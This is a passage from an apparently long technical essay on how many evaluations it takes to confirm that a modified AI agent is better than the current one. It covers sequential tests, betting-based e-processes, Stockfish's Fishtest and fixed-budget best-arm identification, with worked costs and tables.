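| 5% | 80% | 38,100 | 26,800 |
| 1% | 80% | 63,700 | 30,800 |
| 5% | 95% | 53,000 | 53,000 |
| 1% | 95% | 83,500 | 58,200 |

With power at 80 percent, lowering α from 5 to 1 percent raises the minimum number of evaluations by two thirds for a real improvement but by only 15 percent for a candidate with no effect. With α at 5 percent, raising power from 80 to 95 percent raises the minimum by 39 percent for a real improvement and doubles it for a candidate with no effect.

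This difference matters because most candidates may have no effect. In the earlier example of 1,000 candidates with 50 real improvements, lowering α from 5 to 1 percent at 80 percent power raised the share of adopted changes that are better from 46 to 81 percent. If those 50 are one point better and the other 950 do nothing, the stricter limit raises the minimum total number of evaluations for all 1,000 by only about 18 percent. Only a procedure that can stop early on unpromising candidates can benefit. A fixed-length test runs equally long for every candidate, so the stricter limit lengthens all 1,000 tests.

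Kim (2026), in *High-Confidence Minimax Testing with Prescribed Errors*, proves the same pair of requirements for tests on a fixed set of data, including tests where each hypothesis covers many possible distributions. Many standard lower bounds depend only on the sum α + β, which hardly changes if α stays at 5 percent while β shrinks towards zero. Those bounds therefore don't reflect the growing number of evaluations needed to almost never overlook an improvement. In Kim's bound, that number grows with log(1/β).

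The earlier estimate that 36,000 evaluations can detect a one-point gain, with a 5 percent significance level and 80 percent power, is below the minimum of 38,100 because it applies only to a gain on a fixed set of 500 tasks. It came from repeated runs of those tasks, where the score varied by about 1.5 points from run to run. If each run used 500 freshly drawn tasks, the standard deviation near a 50 percent success rate would be about 2.2 points.

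### Rare failures

Some modifications are meant to make a rare failure rarer. Suppose the incumbent deletes a user's files once in 10,000 runs and the candidate does so once in 20,000. The gap is 0.00005 and the average failure rate is 0.000075, so with δ at 5 percent the minimum is

8 × 0.000075/0.00005² × 2.12 ≈ 509,000.

The pass/fail formula is an approximation for gaps that are small compared with the rates, but here one rate is twice the other. Calculating c\* exactly gives about 498,000, so the approximation still works well. The tester needs about 500,000 runs.

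Nearly all of those runs succeed, and most of the evidence comes from the few that fail. In 250,000 runs of each version, the tester would expect about 25 failures from the incumbent and 12 or 13 from the candidate. Even a long record without failures is weak evidence. A version that fails once in 20,000 runs has a 61 percent chance of completing 10,000 runs without a failure, and a version that fails twice as often has a 37 percent chance.

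For rare failures, showing that a candidate has halved a failure rate of p takes at least about 50/p evaluations. The minimum is about 5,000 for a 1 percent failure rate and 50,000 for a 0.1 percent rate, so the safer a system already is, the more evaluations it takes to confirm the same relative improvement.

Rare failures have low variance, which reduces the number of evaluations needed. Near a success rate of 50 percent, detecting a gap of 0.00005 would take 1.7 billion evaluations instead of 500,000. But the tester has to choose a procedure that makes use of the low variance. Kaufmann and colleagues analyze a simple rule that compares the difference in average scores with a threshold that is safe for any scores between 0 and 1. That threshold allows for the largest possible variance, so the rule would need about 1.7 billion evaluations even when failures are rare. They instead recommend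 a test that compares the likelihoods of the observed successes and failures, which adapts to rates near 0 or 1.

### What the evaluations cost

An agent run can cost anywhere from a few cents to tens of dollars. Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SWEeper-Bench*, give recent prices for a task on which several agents succeed about half the time. The agent receives the code of a real web application and a one-sentence request to find and fix problems in some part of it, without being told what is wrong. At the average costs and times they measured, the 42,400 evaluations needed for a one-point gap would come to:

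| Agent | Success rate | Cost and time per run | Cost of 42,400 runs | Time, one run after another | Time, 1,000 runs at once |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 51.5% | $0.35, 42 minutes | $15,000 | 3.4 years | 30 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | 56.5% | $5.73, 14 minutes | $243,000 | 1.1 years | 10 hours |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 56.5% | $11.76, 28 minutes | $499,000 | 2.3 years | 20 hours |

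The AI verifier that Yao and colleagues use to check each repair costs $0.16 per task, which adds about $6,800 to each total. For the DeepSeek agent, that is nearly half the cost of the runs.

With GPT-6 Astra, the runs needed to confirm a 10-point gain would cost at least $2,400, and the runs for a 0.1-point gain would cost at least $24 million. At the DeepSeek agent's price, the 500,000 runs in the rare-failure example would cost $175,000. AIDE² proposed 99 rewrites in its search. Testing that many to this standard with the DeepSeek agent would cost about $1.5 million if every rewrite differed from the incumbent by one point.

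Prices on other benchmarks vary even more. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) reports prices from $0.08 to $32.00 per SWE-bench task, depending on the model and the software around it. At those prices, 42,400 runs would cost between $3,400 and $1.4 million.

Published prices can also be wrong. When Srinivasan and Menzies recalculated costs from the agents' token logs, they found that one benchmark run listed at $489.29 should have been listed at $41.76. The error came from how the published figure counted cached prompts. Their own figures cover only model tokens, not hosting, external tools or human review.

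Time is usually easier to reduce than cost, because separate evaluations can run in parallel. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* describes a system that cuts evaluation time from weeks to hours by spreading runs over hundreds of virtual machines. Its 21,730 agent runs, covering nine models and nine benchmarks, cost about $40,000. Confirming a single one-point gain would take about twice as many evaluations.

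### What known success rates would save

The tester in these examples knows neither version's success rate. If the tester knew that one version solves 51 percent of tasks and the other 50 percent, and only had to find out which was which, the only alternative to rule out would be the same two rates swapped. Each version's rate would then differ by a full point between the two possibilities instead of half a point, so each evaluation would provide four times as much evidence. The minimum would fall from 42,400 evaluations to about 10,600, and the cost with GPT-6 Astra from $243,000 to about $61,000.

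Wald's sequential probability ratio test achieves this saving. It adds up the evidence after each pair of scores and stops once the total is large enough in either direction. For normally distributed scores, Kaufmann and colleagues give the average number of evaluations as about 2σ²/Δ² × log(1/δ), compared with 8σ²/Δ² × log(1/δ) when the means are unknown. The saving depends on stopping early, because a test of fixed length needs about 8σ²/Δ² × log(1/δ) evaluations even if the tester knows both means.

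Knowing only the incumbent's rate would reduce the minimum just as much, because the tester would not have to evaluate the incumbent and the candidate would have to fall the full point in the second world. But the tester would need to know that rate to within a margin much smaller than the gap. Near 50 percent, measuring it with a standard error of a tenth of a point takes 250,000 evaluations. That could be worthwhile if the tester compares many candidates with the same incumbent, but a system that adopts a new version has to measure the new incumbent's rate from scratch.

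When the rates are known, real tests come close to the theoretical minimum. Balsubramani applied Wald's test to a marketing experiment in which 1.25 percent of customers who received an e-mail made a purchase, compared with 0.57 percent of customers who received none. He used the test to compare the e-mail group's purchases, and separately its visits to the store's website, with the known rates for the other group. For error limits from 10 percent down to 0.01 percent, the test needed 2 to 14 percent more observations than Wald's lower bound.

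The minimum is much harder to reach when the rates are unknown. Balsubramani also ran procedures to find the most accurate of 34 image classifiers or 11 language models without knowing their accuracies. With a stopping threshold proven to keep the error rate below 10 percent, two procedures that adapt their sampling to the scores used 9 to 15 times the minimum number of evaluations. Most of the excess came from the cautious threshold, which kept the procedures testing until errors were far rarer than the 10 percent allowed.

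## Choosing when to stop testing

The minimum number of evaluations depends so heavily on the gap between the systems that a tester who doesn't know the gap can't plan the length of a test. The tester can instead watch the scores as they arrive and stop when they show a convincing difference, as long as the stopping rule accounts for how often the tester looks.

### How repeated checking inflates the error

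Suppose the tester runs both versions on each new task. A task that both versions solve or both fail does not favor either one, so the tester can compare the versions using only the discordant pairs, the tasks on which exactly one version succeeds. If the versions are equally good, the candidate wins each discordant pair with probability one half.

An ordinary 5 percent significance test adopts the candidate if a fair coin would do at least as well no more than 5 percent of the time. After 20 discordant pairs the candidate needs 15 wins, and a candidate with no effect gets that many 2.1 percent of the time. Now suppose the tester applies the same test after every pair and stops at the first significant result:

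| Result at which the test can first succeed | Chance of stopping there if the versions are equal | Running total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 wins in 5 pairs | 3.1% | 3.1% |
| 7 in 8 | 2.0% | 5.1% |
| 9 in 11 | 1.2% | 6.3% |
| 10 in 13 | 1.6% | 7.9% |
| 12 in 16 | 0.9% | 8.8% |
| 13 in 18 | 1.1% | 9.9% |

Each of these results would be significant if the tester had planned to look only then. But six checks give a candidate with no effect six opportunities to pass by chance, and by the 20th pair it has passed almost 10 percent of the time. The false positive rate rises with more checks. For normally distributed scores and a two-sided 5 percent test, it is about 19 percent with ten evenly spaced checks and about 37 percent with 100, and it approaches 100 percent as the number of checks grows without limit.

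### Wald's test

Wald's sequential probability ratio test avoids this problem by comparing two hypotheses the tester names in advance, for example that the candidate has no effect and that it is one point better. Suppose both versions solve about half of their tasks, and their results on each task are independent. A candidate that is one point better then wins 51 percent of discordant pairs. As with the coin that lands heads 51 percent of the time, each win multiplies the evidence by 1.02 and each loss by 0.98.

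The tester adds up the logarithms of these multipliers, starting from zero. With a false acceptance limit α and a missed improvement limit β, the rule is:

- adopt the candidate when the total reaches log((1 − β)/α);
- reject it when the total falls to log(β/(1 − α));
- otherwise, run another task.

If both limits are 5 percent, the tester stops when the total reaches +2.94 or −2.94. Any record that reaches +2.94 is at least 19 times as probable with a better candidate as with one that has no effect. A candidate with no effect therefore reaches +2.94 at most about 5 percent of the time, however often the tester checks.

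Half of the tasks produce a discordant pair and each task takes two evaluations, so a discordant pair costs four evaluations on average. The test then performs as follows:

| True gain, in percentage points | Average evaluations | Chance of adoption |
| --- | --- | --- |
| −1 | 20,000 | under 0.1% |
| 0 | 53,000 | 5% |
| 0.5 | 87,000 | 50% |
| 1 | 53,000 | 95% |
| 2 | 20,000 | over 99.9% |

The 53,000 evaluations equal the theoretical minimum for these error limits. A fixed-length test with the same limits takes about 108,000, so Wald's test needs about half as many on average when either of the two hypotheses it was designed for is true. It also needs fewer on average when the true gain is halfway between them, where it is slowest. A single run can still take many more evaluations than the average, and laboratories that cap the number have to decide what to do when a test reaches the cap.

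The drawback is that the tester must choose the gain to look for. A candidate that is 0.2 points better is a real improvement, but this test will usually reject it. Looking for a gain of 0.2 points instead would make the test about 25 times as long for candidates with no effect.

### Robbins's rule

Herbert Robbins proposed a rule in 1970 that needs no such choice. As Kaufmann and colleagues describe it, the tester evaluates both versions equally often, stops when the difference between their total scores is large enough, and names the leader. After t evaluations of scores with variance σ², the difference must exceed

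√(2σ²(t + 1) log((t + 1)/(2δ))).

If the versions are equal, the typical difference grows in proportion to √t by chance alone. The boundary has to grow a little faster, which the logarithm ensures. With δ at 5 percent, the leader must be 4.3 standard deviations ahead after 1,000 evaluations and 5.5 ahead after 298,000. An ordinary one-sided test requires a lead of 1.6 standard deviations regardless of the number of evaluations.

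For pass/fail scores near 50 percent, this means stopping at a lead of 13.6 points after 1,000 evaluations, 4.8 points after 10,000 or 1.7 points after 100,000. A candidate with a measured lead of exactly one point crosses the boundary after about 298,000 evaluations. The test therefore ends sooner when the gap is larger, and the tester doesn't have to guess the size of the gap in advance.

Those 298,000 evaluations are seven times the minimum of 42,400. For normally distributed scores with equal variances, Robbins's rule approaches the minimum as δ shrinks to zero, because log(1/δ) eventually becomes much larger than log t. But at a δ of 5 percent, log(1/δ) is only 3.0, while log t is 12.6 after 298,000 evaluations, so most of the evidence the rule requires compensates for repeated checking.

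### Betting against the candidate having no effect

An e-process measures evidence as the winnings from a series of bets. *E-values as statistical evidence* (Chugg, Ramdas and Grünwald, 2026) defines it as a running quantity that is never negative and whose average is at most 1 at any stopping time if the hypothesis under test is true. A stopping time can depend on everything the tester has seen so far, but not on future results.

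To test the hypothesis that a candidate is no better than the incumbent, the tester starts with $1 of imaginary money. Before each discordant pair, the tester stakes part of it, at even odds, on the candidate winning. With a false acceptance limit of α, the tester adopts the candidate when the money reaches 1/α, or $20 for a limit of 5 percent. ZayxShawn (2026), in *PACE*, uses this rule to decide which changes an agent may make to itself, with a stake of half the current wealth. A win multiplies the wealth by 1.5 and a loss multiplies it by 0.5. One possible sequence is:

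| Discordant pair | Winner | Wealth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | candidate | $1.50 |
| 2 | candidate | $2.25 |
| 3 | incumbent | $1.13 |
| 4 | candidate | $1.69 |
| 5 | candidate | $2.53 |
| 6 | candidate | $3.80 |
| 7 | incumbent | $1.90 |
| 8 | candidate | $2.85 |
| 9 | candidate | $4.27 |
| 10 | candidate | $6.41 |
| 11 | candidate | $9.61 |
| 12 | candidate | $14.42 |
| 13 | candidate | $21.62 |

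The tester adopts the candidate after the 13th pair. Someone repeating the ordinary significance test would have stopped after the 11th, with 9 wins, when the wealth was still below $10.

The guarantee comes from Ville's inequality, which Jean Ville published in 1939. If the candidate is no better, it wins each discordant pair at most half the time, so betting on it at even odds can't raise the average wealth. Suppose the tester stops when the wealth reaches $20, or after n pairs at the latest. The average wealth at the end is at most $1, because stopping early doesn't make an unfavorable game favorable. Let P be the probability of having reached $20. The wealth is never negative, so its average is at least 20P. This means 20P ≤ 1, so P is at most 5 percent. This is true for every n, so it is also true for a test with no end. If the threshold is 1/α dollars instead of $20, the same steps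 give P ≤ α.

The proof works for any stake, and the tester may change the stake after every pair, provided each bet comes before the result. It does not guarantee that a better candidate will pass. With a stake of one half, the wealth tends to grow only if the candidate wins more than 63 percent of discordant pairs. A candidate that wins 51 percent of them is a real improvement, but the tester's wealth will usually shrink.

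The best stake for that candidate is 2 percent. A win then multiplies the wealth by 1.02 and a loss by 0.98, which are the multipliers in Wald's test. Reaching $20 takes about 15,000 discordant pairs, or 60,000 evaluations. Betting too much is worse than betting too little. With a stake of 1 percent, the logarithm of the wealth grows at three quarters of the best rate, but at 4 percent it doesn't grow.

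Chugg and colleagues give two warnings about reading the wealth. Low wealth is not necessarily evidence that the candidate is useless, because a tester who bets nothing stays at $1 forever. And a measure that is valid at each fixed time may still fail when the tester chooses when to stop. The betting version is safe because each bet is fair given all the earlier results. For the same reason, a laboratory can stop a test at $6 and later continue from $6 with fresh tasks. Doing this with an ordinary significance test would bring back the problem of repeated checking.

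### The price of not knowing the gap

A tester who can't guess the right stake can split the first dollar equally among several accounts, such as seven that stake 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on down to 1/128 of their money. The total wealth is still an e-process, because none of the accounts can be expected to gain if the candidate is no better. For a one-point improvement, the account staking 1/64 grows nearly as fast as one staking the ideal 2 percent, but it starts with only a seventh of a dollar, so it must grow 140-fold instead of 20-fold to reach $20. That takes about 104,000 evaluations instead of 60,000.

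Halving Δ, the smallest gap the tester wants to detect, requires one more account, so the number of accounts grows as log(1/Δ). Dividing the money among them raises the required evidence by the logarithm of their number, which adds a log log(1/Δ) term.

The law of the iterated logarithm explains why no method can remove the log log(1/Δ) term. Under this law, the sum of k independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1 keeps returning to heights close to √(2k log log k) as k grows, but eventually stays below any curve that is higher by a fixed percentage. The sum is therefore certain to eventually cross a boundary set at a fixed number of standard deviations, even though the true mean is 0. To guard against false wins in near-ties, the boundary must rise at least about as fast as √(2k log log k). A candidate with a true lead of Δ gains Δ per pair on average, so it needs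 a number of pairs proportional to log log(1/Δ)/Δ² to get above such a boundary.

This argument covers rules that compare a total with a boundary, but Farrell proved in 1964 that any test with a guaranteed error rate for every nonzero gap needs the same extra factor of evaluations as the gap shrinks. According to Kaufmann and colleagues, Jamieson and others showed in 2014 that this factor is also the best possible for best-arm identification. A procedure designed for a particular gap, such as Wald's test, can avoid the factor if that gap is guessed correctly, but no procedure can avoid it at every small gap.

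In practice the factor hardly matters beside 1/Δ². The known procedures that achieve it use a number of evaluations proportional to 1/Δ² × (log(1/δ) + log log(1/Δ)), so with δ at 5 percent the two parts compare like this:

| Gap, in percentage points | 1/Δ² | log log(1/Δ) | log(1/δ) + log log(1/Δ) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 100 | 0.83 | 3.83 |
| 1 | 10,000 | 1.53 | 4.52 |
| 0.1 | 1 million | 1.93 | 4.93 |
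| 0.01 | 100 million | 2.22 | 5.22 |

Shrinking the gap from one point to a hundredth of a point multiplies 1/Δ² by 10,000 but raises the last column by only 15 percent. The curve in the law of the iterated logarithm rises so slowly that it takes about 10³⁹ draws to reach three standard deviations.

### How the boundaries compare in simulation

The choice of boundary matters more than the log log term suggests, because the boundary needed for a proof is often higher than necessary. Kaufmann and colleagues compared several boundaries by simulating normally distributed scores with variance 0.25 and a gap of 0.01. They ran a million simulations for each setting. The complexity of this problem, the factor that multiplies log(1/δ) in the minimum when δ is small, is 20,000.

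Their boundaries all have the same form as Robbins's, with a different amount of required evidence. For δ at 5 percent, the last column gives the point at which a candidate with a measured lead of exactly 0.01 would cross each one:

| Evidence required after t evaluations | Status of the guarantee | Evaluations at the crossing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| log(1/δ) | valid only for one check at a preset time | 60,000 |
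| log((log t + 1)/δ) | conjectured | 111,000 |
| log(1/δ) + 3 log log(1/δ) + 1.5 log log(et/2) | proved | 202,000 |
| about log((t + 1)/(2δ)), Robbins's rule | proved | 298,000 |

In the simulations, a boundary of log(t/δ), which is close to Robbins's, took about three times as long as the other methods for comparable error rates. The conjectured boundary kept the error rate below δ, while the unadjusted boundary, log(1/δ), sometimes let it exceed δ on difficult problems.

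The proved boundary in the third row, which Kaufmann and colleagues derived from their own version of the law of the iterated logarithm, would therefore require about 80 percent more evaluations than the conjectured one. A laboratory might reasonably use the conjectured boundary after checking it by simulation on scores like its own. The extra evaluations for the proved boundary are easier to justify when an acceptance rule has to run for years without supervision.

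### Fishtest

The developers of Stockfish, a free chess program stronger than any human player, face a problem much like that of a self-improving agent. Volunteers propose small changes to the code, most of them worth little or nothing, and the project must decide which to adopt. Its testing system, Fishtest, runs games between the modified and current versions on many contributors' computers and uses a form of Wald's test to decide when to stop.

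According to Stockfish's *Fishtest Mathematics*, Fishtest uses a generalized version of Wald's test that replaces unknown quantities, such as the frequency of draws, with their best estimates from the games so far. This version behaves like the original when the error limits are very small, so its guarantee is approximate. Fishtest also scores games in pairs, with five possible outcomes from two losses to two wins, which substantially reduces the number of games needed.

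The developers state the two hypotheses in "normalized Elo", a chess rating difference adjusted for how much results vary, so the expected length of a test depends only on the two values they choose. Chessprogramming wiki's *Sequential Probability Ratio Test* lists these values as 0 and 2 for the short test and 0.5 and 2.5 for the long test. A change must pass both tests. Stockfish's *Creating my first test* gives each side 10 seconds plus 0.1 seconds per move in the short test, and 60 seconds plus 0.6 seconds per move in the long one. The evidence limits are ±2.94, which correspond to a 5 percent error rate in each direction.

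*Dev Builds » 20251228-1355* (Next Chess Move, 2025) reproduces the message attached to a code change with typical test results. The change passed the short test after 141,120 games, with 36,860 wins and 36,390 losses, and the long test after 66,576 games. Given the variance in the results, a gain of 2 on the normalized rating scale means scoring about 50.15 percent against the current version, a difference of 0.3 percentage points between the two versions' scores. By Wald's formulas, the short test should take about 160,000 games on average if the true gain is 0 or 2, and about 260,000 if it is 1. Confirming a 0.3-point gap between two agents that solve half their tasks would take about 600,000 evaluations. Chess needs fewer games partly because draws and paired games reduce the variance.

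Individual tests vary greatly in length. One change from September 2025 passed the short test after 35,872 games (Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20250928-1856* (2025)), and another from that month passed it after 263,680 (Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20250928-1849* (2025)). In Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20251101-1002* (2025), a change passed the short test after 134,144 games and then failed the long one after 75,360.

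Requiring both tests makes false acceptances much rarer than 5 percent. If a change has the same value at both speeds, Wald's formulas imply that a change with no effect passes both tests about once in 1,700 attempts, while a change worth 2 on the normalized scale passes about 77 percent of the time. The short games also filter out most useless changes before Fishtest uses computer time on the long games. The December change scored only about one ordinary Elo point better than the version before it, but gains this small can add up. Stockfish 18 gained up to 46 points over Stockfish 17.

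Fishtest requires only that code simplifications do little harm, so the hypotheses for them become −1.75 and 0.25. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260824-1629* (2026) shows these settings still in use in August 2026, with passes after 41,504 short games and 111,234 long ones. A simplification can pass while losing slightly more games than it wins. One in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260208-1422* (2026) passed with 133,271 wins and 133,575 losses, but its short test took 517,472 games, about twice the average for the slowest case.

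## Working with a fixed number of evaluations

Fishtest can let a close test run for half a million games because volunteers supply the computers. A laboratory that pays for every run may instead set the number of evaluations in advance, use them all, and adopt whichever version scores higher. It then needs to know how often that choice will be wrong.

### One run of a 500-task benchmark

Suppose each version attempts each of 500 tasks once, both succeed about half the time, and all the results are independent. A single result has variance 0.25, so each version's average score has variance 0.25/500 = 0.0005. The variances add, so the difference between the two averages has a standard error of √(0.0005 + 0.0005), or about 3.2 percentage points.

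The worse version comes out ahead when chance shifts the difference by more than the true gap. A gap of 2 points is 2/3.16 = 0.63 standard errors, and a normally distributed quantity falls that far below its mean 26 percent of the time. The same calculation for other gaps, and for a benchmark four times as long, gives:

| True gap, in percentage points | Wrong choice with 500 tasks per version | Wrong choice with 2,000 tasks per version |
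| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 38% | 26% |
| 2 | 26% | 10% |
| 5 | 6% | 0.08% |
| 10 | 0.08% | about 1 in 8 billion |

With a 2-point gap, the laboratory picks the worse version about one time in four, but its average loss is only about half a point.

### The limit on how fast errors can fall

Once the gap is several standard errors wide, extra evaluations reduce the error very quickly. For normally distributed scores with variance σ², a total of T evaluations divided equally gives an error of at most

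e^(−TΔ²/(8σ²)).

Theorem 12 of Kaufmann and colleagues shows that, when comparing two versions, the error can't keep falling faster than about e^(−rT) as the budget T grows, where the rate r depends on the two versions' score distributions. This exponential limit applies to every procedure whose error goes to zero on every problem as the budget grows.

The proof uses Lemma 1 again with the two worlds swapped. Let p be the chance of an error in the actual world, where the candidate is better. In a second world, where the incumbent is better, a procedure with a large budget almost never names the candidate, while in the actual world it does so with probability 1 − p. By Lemma 1, testing records from the second world must then contain, on average, evidence of at least about log(1/p) against the actual world. But T evaluations can supply at most T times the larger of the two versions' KL divergences,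 so p can't be much smaller than e^(−T × that divergence). The rate r is the smallest value of this divergence over all such second worlds.

The swap reverses the order of the two distributions in each KL divergence. With fixed confidence, the divergence measures how quickly scores from the actual world build up evidence against the second world, whereas with a fixed budget it determines roughly how often the actual world produces scores that look typical of the second one. For the coin that lands heads 90 percent of the time, n flips give an average of 0.368n in evidence that the coin isn't fair. The chance that only half of the n flips land heads falls roughly as e^(−0.511n), where 0.511 is the divergence in the other direction.

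### Does a fixed budget cost more or less?

For normally distributed scores with known variances, the KL divergence depends only on the squared distance between the means, so it is the same in both directions. The two settings therefore require the same number of evaluations when δ is very small. Kaufmann and colleagues show that a simple fixed plan achieves this number by dividing the evaluations in the same proportions as before.

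Wald's test saves three quarters of the evaluations only because the tester knows both means and just has to rule out that the two systems' means are swapped. A fixed-length test fails after a smaller deviation, when the two observed averages meet at the midpoint between the true means. If the means are unknown, a test that stops early also has to rule out that both means equal that midpoint, so it loses its advantage.

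At ordinary error levels, a fixed budget can appear to need fewer evaluations than a fixed-confidence procedure. With a true gap of one point and success rates near 50 percent, 27,000 evaluations are enough for a 5 percent error, compared with the fixed-confidence minimum of 42,400. But the error stays within 5 percent only if the gap is at least one point. If the gap is half a point, the error rises to 21 percent, while a fixed-confidence procedure must still keep it within 5 percent. In simulations by Kaufmann and colleagues, fixed-confidence procedures usually needed about twice as many evaluations on average as fixed-budget ones for the same error probability.

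For pass/fail scores, testing with a fixed budget needs fewer evaluations than testing to a fixed confidence, even in the limit of very small error probabilities, because the divergence changes value when its two arguments are swapped. Suppose a version fails 1 percent of the time. The chance that it fails on 20 percent of n tasks falls roughly as e^(−0.43n), but n typical results supply only 0.18n of evidence against a true failure rate of 20 percent. Misleading results are therefore rarer than the fixed-confidence calculation implies.

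A fixed budget saves a large share of the evaluations only when the two versions are very different. If both versions get the same number of evaluations, the saving is about 24 percent when the success rates are 99 and 50 percent, about 9 percent when the failure rates are 1 and 0.1 percent, and far less than 0.1 percent when the success rates are 51 and 50 percent.

### Successive Rejects

With three or more versions, the tester also has to decide how to divide the budget among them. Dividing it equally wastes evaluations on versions that are clearly worse. *Best Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandits* (Audibert, Bubeck and Munos, 2010) introduced a procedure called Successive Rejects, which evaluates all the remaining versions equally often, drops the one with the lowest average, and repeats until one is left.

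Suppose five versions have true success rates of 55, 53, 50, 50 and 45 percent, and the budget is 10,000 evaluations. The procedure sets the length of each phase in advance:

| Versions remaining | Evaluations of each by the end of the phase |
| --- | --- |
| 5 | 1,121 |
| 4 | 1,402 |
| 3 | 1,869 |
| 2 | 2,803 |

Dividing the evaluations equally would give each version 2,000. Successive Rejects gives the last two versions 40 percent more, which lowers the chance of a wrong choice from about 10 percent to about 7 percent.

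The budget the procedure needs depends on the hardness measure H₂. When k versions remain, each has received a number of evaluations proportional to 1/k. To separate the best version from the k-th best, which is worse by a gap of Δₖ, that number must be large compared with 1/Δₖ². The budget must therefore be large compared with k/Δₖ² for every k, and H₂ is the largest of these values. In the example, these values are 5,000 for the second-best version, 1,200 and 1,600 for the next two, and 500 for the worst, so H₂ is 5,000.

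With K versions, the error of Successive Rejects is at most

K(K − 1)/2 × e^(−(T − K)/(H₂ log(2K))).

This guarantee greatly overstates the chance of error. At 10,000 evaluations its bound is above 1, so it guarantees nothing. The bound falls to 5 percent only at about 61,000 evaluations, when the actual chance of error in the example is about 0.01 percent.

### The price of not knowing how hard the problem is

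A related measure, H, is the sum of 1/Δ² over all the versions, where Δ for the best version is its lead over the runner-up. H is 5,900 in the example, and it always lies between H₂ and H₂ log(2K).

A tester who knows H in advance can use a procedure whose error falls roughly as e^(−T/H), apart from constants. Fixed-confidence procedures achieve the equivalent without knowing H, so researchers generally expected the same to be possible with a fixed budget. Carpentier and Locatelli (2016), in *Tight (Lower) Bounds for the Fixed Budget Best Arm Identification Bandit Problem*, proved that it isn't. For any procedure, if the budget is large enough, there is at least one problem on which the error is at least

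1/6 × e^(−400T/(H log K)).

The constant 400 makes this bound useless for planning an experiment, but the log K matters because a tester who doesn't know H may need a budget larger by a factor proportional to it.

The proof starts with one version that succeeds half the time and others that fall short of it by steadily larger amounts. For each of the others, it creates a new problem in which that version's success rate is as far above 50 percent as it was below. When the scores look like those of the original problem, they can't be used to identify which version, if any, has been raised. To get an error near e^(−T/H) on every new problem, the procedure would have to give the i-th version a share of the budget roughly proportional to 1/i. But the sum 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/K grows like log K, and the shares can't add up to more than 1, so at least one version gets too few evaluations.

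A fixed-confidence procedure avoids this problem because it can keep testing when the versions turn out to be close. The extra factor is also not inevitable for every group of problems. Carpentier and Locatelli's construction needs problems that differ greatly in difficulty, and they left open whether a procedure could avoid the factor when all the problems are about equally hard.

### Is there one best procedure?

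For the fixed-confidence setting, researchers have found a formula for the minimum number of evaluations each problem requires when δ is very small, and a single procedure that achieves this minimum on every problem. In *Open Problem*, Qin (2022) asked whether the fixed-budget setting has a comparable formula, called a complexity, that a single procedure achieves on every problem.

The natural benchmark is the static oracle, an imaginary tester that knows every version's true success rate but has to fix each version's share of the evaluations in advance and then name the version with the highest average score. In the five-version example, with normally distributed scores of variance 0.25, it would assign about 46 percent of its evaluations to the best version, 45 percent to the second, 4 percent to each of the next two and 1 percent to the worst.

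The oracle is the best fixed plan only when the budget is large. With 10,000 evaluations, it would err about 10 percent of the time, which is worse than Successive Rejects. With 100,000, it would err about 3 times in a billion, compared with about once in a million for Successive Rejects.

*On the Existence of a Complexity in Fixed Budget Bandit Identification* (Degenne, 2023) proved that if a complexity exists, it must equal the static oracle's. It then showed that none exists in two special cases. The first is a comparison of two versions with pass/fail scores, although dividing the evaluations equally comes so close to the oracle there that the loss hardly matters. The second is a comparison of at least e^(80/3) versions (about 380 billion) with normally distributed scores. Whether a complexity exists for any realistic comparison of three or more versions was left open.

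In July 2026, Goldberger, in *Fundamental Limitations of Fixed-Budget Best-Arm Identification*, settled the question for all of them. With three or more versions, no single procedure matches the static oracle on every problem. For any procedure there is a problem on which its error falls more slowly than the oracle's by a factor of at least 1 + log(K)/8. On that problem it needs at least that many times the oracle's budget to reach the same very small error. The result covers pass/fail scores and normally distributed scores with known variance. The proof also gives a sharper factor:

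| Number of versions | 1 + log(K)/8 | Sharper factor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 1.14 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 1.20 | 1.42 |
| 10 | 1.29 | 1.80 |
| 100 | 1.58 | 3.47 |

The proof's idea is easiest to see with three versions. In a baseline problem, version 1 is slightly better than version 2, and version 3 is far behind. Goldberger compares this baseline with two other problems. In one, version 2 is clearly better than version 1 and nothing else has changed. In the other, version 3 is far ahead of both.

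Suppose misleading scores make one of these problems look like the baseline. The procedure will then probably name version 1, which is wrong in both. The only way to guard against this is to collect enough scores from the versions that differ from the baseline to make such a coincidence very unlikely. To match the oracle on the first problem, the procedure must use essentially its whole budget on versions 1 and 2. To match it on the second, it must use at least 17 percent on version 3. While the scores look like the baseline, the procedure can't distinguish the two problems, so it would have to meet both requirements at once, which would take 117 percent of its budget. Each additional version adds another requirement, so the factor grows with K.

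Goldberger extends the proof to pass/fail scores by moving all the success rates close together. Over a small range of success rates, the KL divergence is almost exactly proportional to the squared difference between the rates, as it is to the squared difference between the means for normally distributed scores.

### Turning a stopping rule into a fixed-budget procedure

Five months earlier, Balagopalan, Li and colleagues (2026) had proved an apparently opposite result in *Fixed Budget is No Harder Than Fixed Confidence in Best-Arm Identification*. They convert any fixed-confidence procedure that needs about A log(1/δ) evaluations, where A depends on the problem, into a fixed-budget procedure that needs about the same number, up to logarithmic factors. The tester doesn't need to know A.

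The tester doesn't know which error limit δ the budget can support, so the method tries several, starting with the strictest. With 64,000 evaluations, it might run six stages of about 10,700 each. The first stage runs the original procedure with an error limit of about 1 in 4 billion. If it doesn't finish within its share of the budget, the next stage starts again with a limit of 1 in 65,536, and later stages use 1 in 256, 1 in 16, 1 in 4 and 1 in 2. The method returns the first answer it gets, which is very reliable if the problem is easy enough for an early stage to finish. Harder problems finish only at a later stage, with a looser error limit, or not at all.

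The two results are compatible because they describe performance with different precision. Goldberger proved that no procedure can match the oracle exactly on every problem, but the shortfall may be only 17 percent, which is too small to matter in a result that holds up to logarithmic factors. With the six stages above, the guarantee allows the converted procedure to need about 24 times A log(1/δ) evaluations. Balagopalan and colleagues note that their result doesn't imply that one procedure achieves the best possible rate everywhere.

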